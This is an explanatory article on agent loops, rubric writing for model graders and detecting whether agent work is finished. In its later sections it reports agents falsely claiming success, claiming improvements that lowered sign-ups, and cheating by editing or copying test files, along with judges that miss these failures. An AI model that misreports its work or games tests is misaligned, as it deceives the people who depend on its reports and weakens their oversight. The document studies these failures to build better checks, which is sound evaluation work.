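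Yet the scores of the two models with the largest context windows hardly depended on how often compaction occurred. The agents could recover their progress by rereading files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. For the latency goal, a summary will probably keep "below 120 ms" but may drop "edit only the checkout service". An evaluator that checks only the benchmark and the tests won't detect the loss.

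An agent can also lose its instructions for checking completion. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* reports a problem in which compaction in the middle of a turn removed the goal prompt and its audit requirements. The agent could then take passing tests as proof that it had finished. A proposed fix is to add the prompt again after compaction, which would use 500 to 1,000 tokens.

The simplest remedy is to keep the goal word for word. After each compaction, the harness in *RECAP* (2026) retains the original task prompt, followed by the summary and the agent's most recent step. This doesn't protect instructions that the user adds later, so the inbox researchers used a separate program that extracts standing instructions from the conversation and appends them to the summary. The program preserved more than 90% of these instructions, while the ordinary methods they tested preserved an average of 17%.

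Saving the full history to disk is a weaker remedy. When Salle and colleagues did this and told the agent where to find the copy, no model scored reliably better. An agent that has forgotten a rule has no particular reason to look it up. In Claude Code, constraints are probably safest in the goal condition itself, because the evaluator receives it after every turn.

### Loops with no finish line

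Some loops have no "met" exit because there is always a better result to look for. The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs a training experiment of fixed length and measures the result. It keeps the change if the result is the best so far and discards it otherwise. Either way, it records the outcome and tries another change.

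Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes, and found 20 improvements. Together they made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster. The test on a second model was important because a loop that keeps every apparent improvement will also keep some lucky results. If random variation made one useless change in a hundred look better, 700 experiments would produce about seven false improvements. (A loop can also find ways to improve the metric without improving the model.)

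*Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses a similar loop to search for models that are easy to interpret. The agent's instructions are to "Run until manually stopped", and if it stops anyway, the harness sends it "Continue." The researchers usually ended the search after 50 to 200 rounds.

An endless loop normally exits as "interrupted", which does little harm because the best version so far is already saved. But interrupting the loop with the latency goal at 135 ms leaves the developer without the result they asked for. The drawback of an endless loop is that someone has to decide when further searching is no longer worthwhile.

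That decision is hard partly because the keep-or-discard rule affects what the loop can find. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) follows one agent through about 100 experiments on image-recognition models over ten weeks. One early idea produced roughly 80% of the total gain on the first set of images. The agent then made little progress for dozens of experiments.

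Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of the agent's caution to the rule of keeping only immediate improvements. A loop with this rule rejects a change that makes things slightly worse by itself, even if it would help a lot in combination with the next one. The agent started making progress again after it gained access to research papers and permission to make larger changes to the code, so the long plateau did not mean that no improvements were left. The researchers eventually ended the project themselves after another plateau. This was a single run in which several things changed at once, but the argument about the rule doesn't depend on it.

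A developer can set conditions that end a search. The improvement loop in *AgentDisCo* (2026) stops when its score reaches 9, when five rounds in a row fail to beat the best version, or after 20 rounds. These conditions represent a met goal, a lack of progress and an exhausted budget, and the loop should report which one ended it. The five-round limit would have stopped the agent that Safdar and Saadeldin studied far too early, since it recovered only after a much longer plateau.

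*ENVOPT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) stops its loop when results on a separate set of tasks get worse. An agent reorganises a company's files and messages so that other agents can use them more cheaply. It keeps changes that reduce the cost on practice tasks, up to a fixed budget for each stage. The harness then tests the new version on the separate tasks, whose answers are hidden. If the cost has risen, or the success rate has fallen by more than a set amount, the loop ends and returns the previous version. On one set of office tasks, the finished version cut the cost of running Claude Haiku 4.5 by 73%.

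Open-ended research can also stop too early. The agents in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tended to accept the first defensible idea and write their report after one shallow pass. An outer loop rejected one such report and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The agent still found nothing that justified replacing the original method, and the loop accepted that conclusion.

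## How do you write a rubric that makes quality gradable?

No test suite can determine whether a financial model is good, so someone has to describe what a good one contains. A rubric does this by splitting one large judgement into smaller ones. Two graders who disagree about whether a spreadsheet is a good valuation of Costco will probably still agree about whether it contains five years of revenue.

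Anthropic's manual for Managed Agents includes a sample rubric with twelve criteria for a discounted cash flow model, which estimates what a company is worth by forecasting the cash it will produce and giving less weight to cash that arrives later. In Managed Agents, a separate grader checks the files after each round. One criterion is "Uses historical revenue data from the last 5 fiscal years". A grader can check this by opening the sheet, counting the years and comparing the figures with the company's annual reports.

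"Growth rate assumptions are explicitly stated and reasonable" is much harder to grade. It joins two requirements, so a model that clearly states an absurd growth rate is half right, and a yes-or-no verdict can't record that. The word "reasonable" also leaves the real decision to the grader. A developer could replace the criterion with these two:

- The "Assumptions" sheet gives a revenue growth rate for every forecast year.
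- Each rate is within 3 percentage points of the company's average growth over the last five years, or the sheet gives a reason for the difference and a source that supports it.

If revenue has been growing at 8% a year, a forecast of 9% passes without a stated reason. A forecast of 12% needs one, such as a published plan to open more stores. Some judgement remains, because the rubric's author had to choose the 3-point threshold and the grader still has to decide whether the source supports the reason. But these questions are narrower than whether a forecast is reasonable, and a person can check the answers.

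A criterion can also look precise but omit a value it depends on. The same rubric caps the terminal growth rate, which applies after the forecast ends, at long-term GDP growth. It doesn't give a figure for GDP growth, so one grader might use 2% and another 4%. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists this among nine ways a rubric can fail, along with vague terms such as "reasonable" and criteria that combine several requirements.

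### Making the grader look for evidence

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide for developers using Managed Agents, warns that a grader will approve everything by default. If the criterion is "check that the brief covers demand charges", the grader can pass the brief after skimming it and seeing a paragraph on the subject. The guide's version of the criterion tells the grader to find the section and confirm that it gives a cost per kilowatt or a share of operating costs.

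In their example, an agent wrote a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The grader rejected the first draft because it had no figure for demand charges and took a charging company's net loss from a news article, when the rubric required the company's annual or quarterly report. The agent then cited a press release that the company had filed with the US financial regulator. The grader rejected this too, though a looser rubric would have accepted it because it was on the regulator's website. The third version passed.

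Even so, the grader seems to have overlooked whether the report was current. The rubric required the company's most recent report, but the grader accepted a figure for 2024 in a run that took place in May 2026. In its explanation, the grader confirmed the type of source but did not mention whether a newer report existed. A stricter criterion would require the grader to write down the date of the latest report it could find.

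Nowicki and Bhat also recommend listing shortcuts that don't count, and telling the grader what to ignore so that it doesn't send work back over small points of style. They advise defining what counts as proof instead of prescribing a command, because the check can't run if the command is unavailable. They prefer a grader that is too strict to one that is too lenient, because the strict one adds an extra round while the lenient one accepts bad work.

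Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, measured how often graders give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 medical answers that had each earned credit on a criterion, then had a model delete the content that met that criterion. GPT-5.4-mini still gave credit to 69.8% of the edited answers, and GPT-4o-mini to 82.0%. Both are small models, so a stronger grader might do better. One answer should have asked where the patient lived but only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, and the grader passed it. Fan and Yoon point out that the wording "considers the patient's location" invites this mistake, while "asks for the patient's location" describes something the grader can look for.

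### Weights and minimums

Once each criterion has a score, the loop needs a way to combine them. The usual method is a weighted average:

R = Σ(wₖ × rₖ) / Σwₖ

Here rₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. Suppose an evaluator scores two websites out of 10, with weights of 3 for design, 3 for originality, 1 for craft (technical matters such as spacing and contrast) and 1 for functionality.

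| | Design (×3) | Originality (×3) | Craft (×1) | Functionality (×1) | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stylish site | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 8.0 |
| Plain site | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.25 |

The stylish site's total is 27 + 27 + 8 + 2 = 64, and dividing by the total weight of 8 gives 8.0. It wins easily, though it barely works. Requiring at least 5 on every criterion would disqualify it, and the plain site would win.

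Changing the weights is a poor substitute for a minimum. The plain site wins only if functionality has a weight above 3.8, which is more than either design or originality has. Even with a weight of 4, the stylish site would win if its functionality score rose from 2 to 3. High scores can make up for a low one in any average, and only a separate rule prevents that.

Recent benchmarks have several such rules. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, the formula multiplies R by 1 if the work meets every mandatory requirement and by 0 otherwise. *KWBench* (2026) also gives zero for missing any mandatory criterion, on the grounds that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads. Work that meets only the mandatory criteria gets 0.40, and the remaining points depend on less important criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*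 (2026) gives zero for failing one essential criterion or for only partly meeting two.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of programming tasks, has two levels of severity for failures. Failing a "blocker" caps the score below full marks, while failing a "gate" reduces it to zero. One gate requires the agent to leave the project's own tests alone, which would catch an agent that deletes failing login tests instead of fixing the login.

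A site that improves from 2 to 4 on functionality still gets an overall score of zero, so an agent working in a loop can't tell that it is making progress. The loop can avoid this by sending back the score for each criterion and applying the minimum only when deciding whether to accept the work.

Each minimum also gives the grader another chance to reject good work by mistake. If a grader wrongly fails good work on 5% of criteria, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 19% of good work when there are four minimums and 75% when there are 27. So it makes sense to reserve minimums for requirements that make the result useless if the agent misses them.

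Long rubrics have the opposite problem, because each criterion is worth so little. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) grades financial spreadsheets on 129 criteria, with weights from 0.08% for the right file extension to 10.36% for accurate final calculations. A spreadsheet that failed only the accuracy criterion would therefore keep almost 90% of the points. Aich and colleagues looked at 60 rubrics written by human experts and found that, in the worst case, work could fail one essential criterion and keep 95% of the points on average. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could rank, less essential criteria tended to have heavier weights. However, GPT-5.5 simulated the panel of five experts that decided which criteria were essential, so some of the disagreements between the panel and the weights may be the model's mistakes.

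Tuning the weights probably matters less than these examples suggest. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) changed only how the criteria's scores were weighted and combined, and found no consistent improvement. Good work tends to score well on most criteria, so the weights mainly decide uneven cases like the stylish site, where a minimum works better.

### Yes-or-no answers and grades

A yes-or-no criterion suits anything that is either present or absent. When quality is a matter of degree, the rubric's author can use a graded scale or split the criterion into several yes-or-no questions. For example, Anthropic's financial rubric requires an analysis of how the valuation changes with both the discount rate and the terminal growth rate. An agent that covers only one rate gets no credit if this is a single yes-or-no criterion, but half the credit if it is split into two.

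Partial credit lets a loop detect progress and separates near misses from hopeless attempts. It can be quite exact for physical measurements. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent writes a program for a metal-cutting machine. The program scores zero if the tool would collide with something or gouge the part. Otherwise, 70% of the score is the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the correct shape, and 30% is the share within 2 mm.

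Splitting a judgement into questions doesn't always make a model grade more like a person. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human grades using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two graders put all the work in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On a test of following instructions, GPT-4o's overall grades had a tau of 0.54 with people's. On yes-or-no questions, tau was 0.17 when the model answered them all in one request, because it tended to answer "yes", and 0.46 when each question had its own request. On essays, adding context and three scored examples also helped GPT-4o. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but asking about one criterion at a time is an easy precaution.

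The range of the scale matters too. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve people and six models grade the same 150 items on three scales. People and models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on a scale from 0 to 10, although the best scale varied between tasks.

Wording a yes-or-no criterion so that "yes" is the good answer also helps. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a criterion that a medical answer meets only if it does not ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer had failed because it asked them, then marked the criterion as met.

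### Grading taste

The four criteria in the website example come from experiments at Anthropic that the engineer Rajasekaran described in 2026. (The weights of 3 and 1 are only an illustration, since Rajasekaran published no numbers.) One agent designed a website and another evaluated it, because agents tend to praise their own work. The criteria were:

- Design quality: whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood.
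- Originality: whether a human designer would recognise deliberate choices. Unmodified stock components fail, as do signs of AI generation such as purple gradients over white cards.
- Craft: whether spacing, colour harmony, contrast and the hierarchy of type are technically sound.
- Functionality: whether people can understand the site, find the main actions and complete their tasks.

Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two criteria but produced bland designs. The weights therefore reflect where the agent needed to improve, not what matters most to a visitor. That makes sense for guiding an agent loop, but the same weights can mislead someone choosing between finished sites.

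Rajasekaran calibrated the evaluator by giving it examples with detailed score breakdowns. This brought its judgement closer to Rajasekaran's preferences and made its scores drift less from round to round. The evaluator used each site in a browser, scored it and wrote a critique. The designing agent then decided whether to refine the design or try a different one. Runs had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. In one run, the designing agent had a polished page for a Dutch art museum by the ninth round. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a 3D gallery with paintings on the walls and doorways between the rooms.

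Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run over the last one. A harness for this kind of work should therefore keep every version so that a person can choose among them.

The designing agent also had the criteria, so their wording influenced the designs directly. Even its first drafts, before any feedback, were better than those it made without criteria. But the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the designs towards one look. A rubric author who wants variety should probably avoid praise that suggests a specific style.

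For whole applications, Rajasekaran adapted the criteria to cover product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. A stage of work failed if it fell below the minimum for any of them. These criteria were still general, so the coding agent and the evaluator agreed on a detailed contract before each stage. The contract for the game maker's level editor, for example, had 27 criteria. The coding agent proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the two agents exchanged files until the evaluator accepted the proposal. The evaluator later tested each criterion in the contract by clicking through the program.

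At first the evaluator was too lenient. It found real faults, then decided they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and changed its instructions to address them. After several rounds, the grading was reasonable, though the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features that were hard to reach.

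With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran dropped the stages and their contracts and ran the evaluator only after the agent had built the whole application. The evaluator still found serious gaps in a music program, including a record button that didn't record sound. But Claude can't hear, so its feedback on the music's quality was less useful.

These experiments show that an evaluator can learn one person's standards fairly well. They had no blind comparison or independent judges, so they are weaker evidence that other people would prefer the results.

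### Starting from a good example

Someone without a rubric can give Claude a piece of work they know is good, ask what makes it good and turn the answer into criteria. Anthropic's manual and Nowicki and Bhat both recommend this over starting from a blank page, but neither gives measurements. *RubricRAG* (2026) offers some indirect support, because its model wrote medical rubrics that were more like the experts' when it could see expert rubrics for similar questions.

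Suppose a firm starts with a valuation that its investment committee praised. Claude might draft a rubric from it that requires a separate sheet of assumptions, a source for every rate, a table of alternative outcomes, 14 tabs and blue headings. A person has to remove the last two requirements, or the grader will reject a good valuation for having nine tabs. Grading a poor valuation with the draft rubric also helps. If the poor valuation scores almost as well as the good one, the rubric is missing whatever made the good one better.

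The rubric's author can then look for bad work that would pass. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer is Paris, and so give full marks to an answer that puts Paris in Asia. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) automates this search. In each of up to seven rounds, one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, a separate judge confirms the defect, and another model repairs the rubric. Grading with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one pass. A developer can similarly ask an agent for the worst valuation that would still pass, much as Trail of Bits has Codex look for loopholes in its draft goals.

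### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced outcomes in May, reports that agents' success rate was up to 10 points higher with outcomes than with an ordinary prompting loop, and that the hardest tasks gained the most. On Anthropic's internal benchmarks, task success improved by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint slides.

These gains are useful if they hold up, but "up to 10 points" is the best result, not the average. Anthropic does not specify the number of tasks, the models, the original success rates or the extra cost. It is also unclear whether the percentages for documents and slides are relative increases or percentage points. If 60% of documents succeeded before, an 8.4% improvement could mean about 65% or 68.4%. Outcomes also add a written rubric, a separate grader and specific feedback all at once, so the comparison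 can't show how much the rubric contributed.

### Rubrics written by models

Writing a rubric for every task takes expert time, so developers increasingly have a model write the first draft. In LangChain's coding agent, a user can type a one-line goal and the agent drafts acceptance criteria, which the user accepts or edits before the agent starts work.

That review is worth the time, because models still write much worse rubrics than people do. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best graders reached an accuracy in the high 50s with model-written rubrics and about 85% with human-written ones. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that most generators of rubrics for financial research named the expert's criteria but left out the values. For example, a rubric might ask for a company's net debt without giving the figure. The field is improving quickly, however. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues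 (2026) had a model write several rubrics, choose the one that best separated a set of sample answers, then fill gaps and remove shallow criteria. Agreement between the resulting scores and those from expert rubrics was 9% higher than for the best competing method.

In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) tested whether revising work to score higher on a generated rubric also raises its score on an expert's, a question more relevant to loops. They collected GPT-5.6-Terra's answers to 105 health questions that had expert rubrics. Three other models wrote rubrics from the questions alone. GPT-5.6-Terra then revised its answers to meet every generated criterion.

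With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the revised answers met only 11% of the expert criteria that the originals had missed. With rubrics from the other two models, there was no clear gain. But when GPT-5.6-Terra changed its answers to fail the generated rubrics, the changed answers also failed 55–70% of the expert criteria that the originals had met. On this test, generated rubrics were good for detecting that an answer had got worse but poor for showing how to improve it. This may be because a good model's answers already meet most of the criteria another model would write, so the criteria they miss are mostly ones that only an expert would notice. This weakness is a problem for a loop that revises work until it passes, and a reason to have an expert add the criteria that a model would leave out.

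### When graders disagree

A good rubric should lead different graders to similar verdicts. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Autorubric* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 2,793 verdicts about research reports. The two models agreed 78.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.53. Kappa was lowest, at 0.31, on the most important criteria for the best system's reports.

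Models can also agree less with people than people do with one another. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human graders had a kappa of 0.82 on yes-or-no criteria. A model's kappa was 0.69 with one grader and 0.64 with the other, and it mostly erred by being too lenient. *FinTrace* (2026) reports a higher agreement score for a model than for people, but the two scores aren't directly comparable. When grading answers to financial tasks from 1 to 5, the model scored 0.72 for agreement with the human consensus, while the people scored 0.57 with one another. These are different statistics, and a consensus is easier to match than an individual because it smooths out personal quirks.

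Han and Kim tried to reduce disagreement among five model graders by having another model rewrite the disputed criteria to make them clearer. For news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a measure similar to kappa, but their agreement with human experts did not improve. On two other sets of tasks, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The rewriting model could tell that a criterion had two readings, but not which one the experts meant. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then asking people what they meant.

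Graders may disagree because they lack information, even when the criteria are well worded. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) studied why doctors disagree when they grade medical answers against the same criteria. Most of the disagreement depended on the individual case, and the study could not explain it. But the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the case lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Two analysts who disagree about a growth forecast for Costco may likewise need the company's expansion plans more than a better definition of "reasonable".

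## Can the agent or a second model tell whether the work is finished?

A grader can check most of a company valuation by reading the spreadsheet, but the message announcing a refund isn't enough to confirm that the refund was made. An agent may tell a customer, clearly and politely, that the money is on its way when no refund exists.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls it false success when an agent claims that a task is complete but the actual state shows that it is not. A crash or a refusal would alert someone, but after a false success the loop ends normally and nobody looks again until the customer complains.

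### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani looked for false successes in 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program grades each run by comparing the final database with the correct final state, so the grade doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The runs came from eight models that are now about a year old, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

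Advani labeled the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success and phrases such as "I'm unable to" as admissions of failure. A person who checked 200 of these labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

Advani also examined AppWorld, in which coding agents do chores in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. An agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so its report needed no interpretation. The table covers the failed runs in both tests.

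| Setting | Failed runs | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline (tau2-bench) | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop (tau2-bench) | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms (tau2-bench) | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Personal apps (AppWorld) | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | – |

The AppWorld figure comes from much older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and from only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani left out the other two because they reported "success" all 2,602 times they wrote a status.

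The telecoms agents may have been more honest because the simulated customer could check the result, whereas in the other two businesses only the agent could change anything. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, it is a good argument for independent checks, but the evidence comes from only one such setting, which had 15 false successes and differed from the others in many ways.

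On tau2-bench, GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but in these runs it used that reasoning to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

These percentages are shares of failures. Someone who reads an agent's claim that it is done needs to know what share of such claims are false, which depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. On tau2-bench, there were 616 false successes and 8,146 real ones, so about 7% of apparent successes were false. The AppWorld agents in the table failed much more often, and 1,425 of their 2,014 reports of success (71%) were false.

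### Why second models missed it

The usual remedy is to have a second model, called a judge, read the transcript. Advani gave about 300 of the tau2-bench runs to five judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judge classified the agent's task as complete or incomplete and output a confidence level, which Advani converted into a suspicion score.

The results use a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses at random scores 0.5.

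The best score from any judge with any prompt was 0.640, which Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's final message. With that message included, it scored 0.576, and adding a checklist of five things to verify made no difference. Even with the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, it scored only 0.632. GPT-4o scored 0.458, slightly worse than chance, when told to go through the run turn by turn.

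Advani attributes the judges' errors to confident wording. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored failed runs 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. This is weak evidence by itself, because an admission of failure is a good reason to mark a run as failed.

A smaller experiment tested the explanation more directly. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last messages of 50 honest failures to confidently claim success, and left the rest of each run unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of the 45 runs that had originally contained an explicit admission of failure. So wording alone can change a verdict, although it usually didn't. Wording can't be the whole explanation, since the judges also did badly when the final message was missing.

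Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers on runs with known outcomes, giving a weight to each word and pair of words. On tasks outside the training data, they scored between 0.83 and 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than these word-count classifiers. A word-count classifier takes about a thousandth of a second per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

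Such a classifier learns which phrases tend to accompany false success in one business, without understanding what they mean. Its score therefore fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on the airline and tested it on the shop, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new business raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83.

The classifier is good enough for choosing which runs a person should check first. Out of 1,000 apparent successes, about 70 would be false. Flagging the 100 most suspicious runs would catch about 50 of those, with 50 false alarms. AUROC is the better measure for comparing the classifier with the best judge, because it doesn't depend on the mix of runs. The classifier scores 0.83 and the judge 0.64. Advani also reports that the judge finds only 13% of false successes when it flags the same share of runs, but that comparison is unfair.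 The published figures imply that nearly half the runs in the judge's sample were false successes, so even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of the sample.

The AppWorld results are also weak evidence of how well judges can tell whether a task is finished. All 200 runs in the sample had failed, and the score measured how well judges separated false claims of success from admitted failures. A perfect judge would have answered "not complete" every time and scored about 0.5. The best judge scored 0.54, and the judges saw only the names of the calls the agent had made, such as a request to view a shopping cart. The classifier's score of 0.95 on AppWorld has a similar problem, because a loop can already tell an admitted failure from a claim of success by reading the status the agent wrote.

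### Stopping early on long jobs

An agent working overnight has many more chances to lose track of what remains than one handling a short customer-service request. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing software that detects extreme weather in climate data. Most models had a limit of 90 minutes per run, and the average run took 239 steps and cost about $10.80.

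At the end of a run, a program inspects the files the agent left. It scores each part of the task from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. This resembles the rubric formula, except that no model does the scoring. A task counts as solved if its average reaches 0.95.

Only 50 of the 782 runs reached that score. Grok 4.5 did best, solving 28.3% of the tasks. Li and colleagues classified 660 of the unsolved runs by how they ended. The agent ran out of time in 518 of them and stopped by itself in 124. So agents had solved the task in at most 29% of the runs they chose to end (50 of 174).

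Some of those agents were probably giving up rather than claiming success. Kimi K2.6's early stops averaged a score of only 0.11. The term "false finish" refers to the 14 runs in which an agent stopped with a score of at least 0.75 but below 0.95. Kimi K2.7 Code, for example, stopped at 0.92 on a database task. On another task, seven models stopped with about 20 minutes left and scores between 0.80 and 0.87.

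That one task accounts for half of the false finishes, which suggests that the task itself was partly the cause. In this benchmark, the checks that agents can run cover only file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the credit depends on hidden, harder inputs, with renamed fields or missing values. An agent that passes every check it can run has some reason to stop, but it could have used the remaining 20 minutes to invent harder inputs of its own.

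Running out of time was about four times as common as stopping early, but it is easier to recognise as unfinished work, because a run that stops early looks exactly like a success. The tests included no Claude or OpenAI GPT-6 models, so they don't show how well the strongest current models decide when to stop.

### Fifty-four claimed improvements

Unlike the tasks in these benchmarks, many goals for autonomous agents, such as getting more people to sign up for a service, have no correct result. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a small experiment with that goal. An agent edited a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text. After each edit, an evaluator accepted the change or restored the previous version.

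A simulator then calculated how many visitors would sign up, based on whether the page had a clear button to click, how large the page was, how many steps the process had and how long the text was. The agent ran on a separate network and could not reach the simulator. The researchers tested this barrier at the start of every run.

They compared three evaluators. The first accepted a change whenever the agent said it was an improvement. The second was a stronger model than the agent, which read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. They prompted it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make a page bigger. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator supervised three runs of six changes, for 54 changes in all.

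The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times. In 56% of cases, sign-ups did not rise.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, out of 18 | Useless or harmful changes accepted, out of 10 | Real improvements rejected, out of 8 | Average sign-ups at best | Average sign-ups at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own report | 18 | 10 | 0 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge reading the files | 9 | 4 | 3 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
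| Simulated sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The website started with about 33 sign-ups, so it improved under every evaluator. In one run that relied on the agent's report, the first three changes removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added testimonials and an email box, both standard advice for such pages. Each addition lowered sign-ups slightly, and the run ended at 91, though the agent's log recorded six improvements.

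The strong judge was better than the agent's report, but 44% of the changes it accepted reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. Making it stricter, as Rajasekaran did with a lenient evaluator, would not have been enough. It accepted a new headline section with bullet points as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected two rewrites on the grounds that they broke some links, although they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. The judge could measure the size of the page, but its input contained no information about how much size mattered to visitors.

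To test this explanation, Park and Choi ran a control task in which success was visible in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge now made no mistakes. In an earlier version that cut off part of the judge's input, 17% of the changes it accepted were useless. The agent's own report was still unreliable, since half of the changes it claimed as improvements met no additional requirement.

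#### How much the pilot can support

This was a pilot with one agent model and one simulated website, and the judge's error rates on the main task are based on 18 changes. The sign-up evaluator got a perfect score because harm was defined by the same number it used to decide, so it could not accept a harmful change. The useful findings are how often the other two evaluators were wrong and that the judge made no errors on the control task.

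The researchers also chose how much each feature of the page mattered. If they had made testimonials attract visitors, the agent and the judge would both have looked better. They defend the design by citing research on online experiments. By some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible in such experiments had no effect or did harm. This makes it likely that real websites have the same problem, but it doesn't make it likely that a judge would be wrong at the same rates.

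They also changed one definition after registering their plans. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect as false progress. By that standard no evaluator made a mistake, because every useless change the evaluators accepted did harm. The new definition seems more sensible, and they report the results under both.

The simulator also may not reflect what the website's owner wants. When the agent removed the email verification step, sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts. The table lists this as one of the judge's mistakes, but many owners would agree with the judge.

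#### Asking for a number instead of a claim

An agent's opinion of its work can be more useful than these 54 claims suggest. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of difficult research questions. The ratings at the last step separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure of the agents' uncertainty had an AUROC above 0.60, partly because agents often abandon one line of search for another.

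A confidence score can be more informative than a claim that is always "yes", because the score can vary. The study's questions had definite answers, though, and the agents had been reading web pages that might confirm them. An agent that has just edited a landing page has read nothing comparable about the edit's effect. For research questions, the study recommends using the final confidence score to decide whether to start again. An overnight loop could, for example, rerun any question that the agent finishes with confidence below a chosen level.

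### Where a model judge did well

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about model judges. It gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program. A judge read each problem and the agent's final program and decided whether the agent had cheated.

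The researchers compared the judges with human reviewers on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which the reviewers confirmed as cheating. On problems with clear and correct tests, GPT-5 caught every known case of cheating and raised one false alarm, while GPT-4.1 and an old version of Claude Sonnet made no errors. The judges made a few more mistakes on nine problems with faulty or ambiguous tests, where people could also disagree about what counted as cheating.

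This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. By the study's rates, only about four of the cheating programs were for problems with clear tests. People reviewed 27 submissions, mainly those that a judge or another automated check had flagged, so a cheating program that passed every check would not appear in the results.

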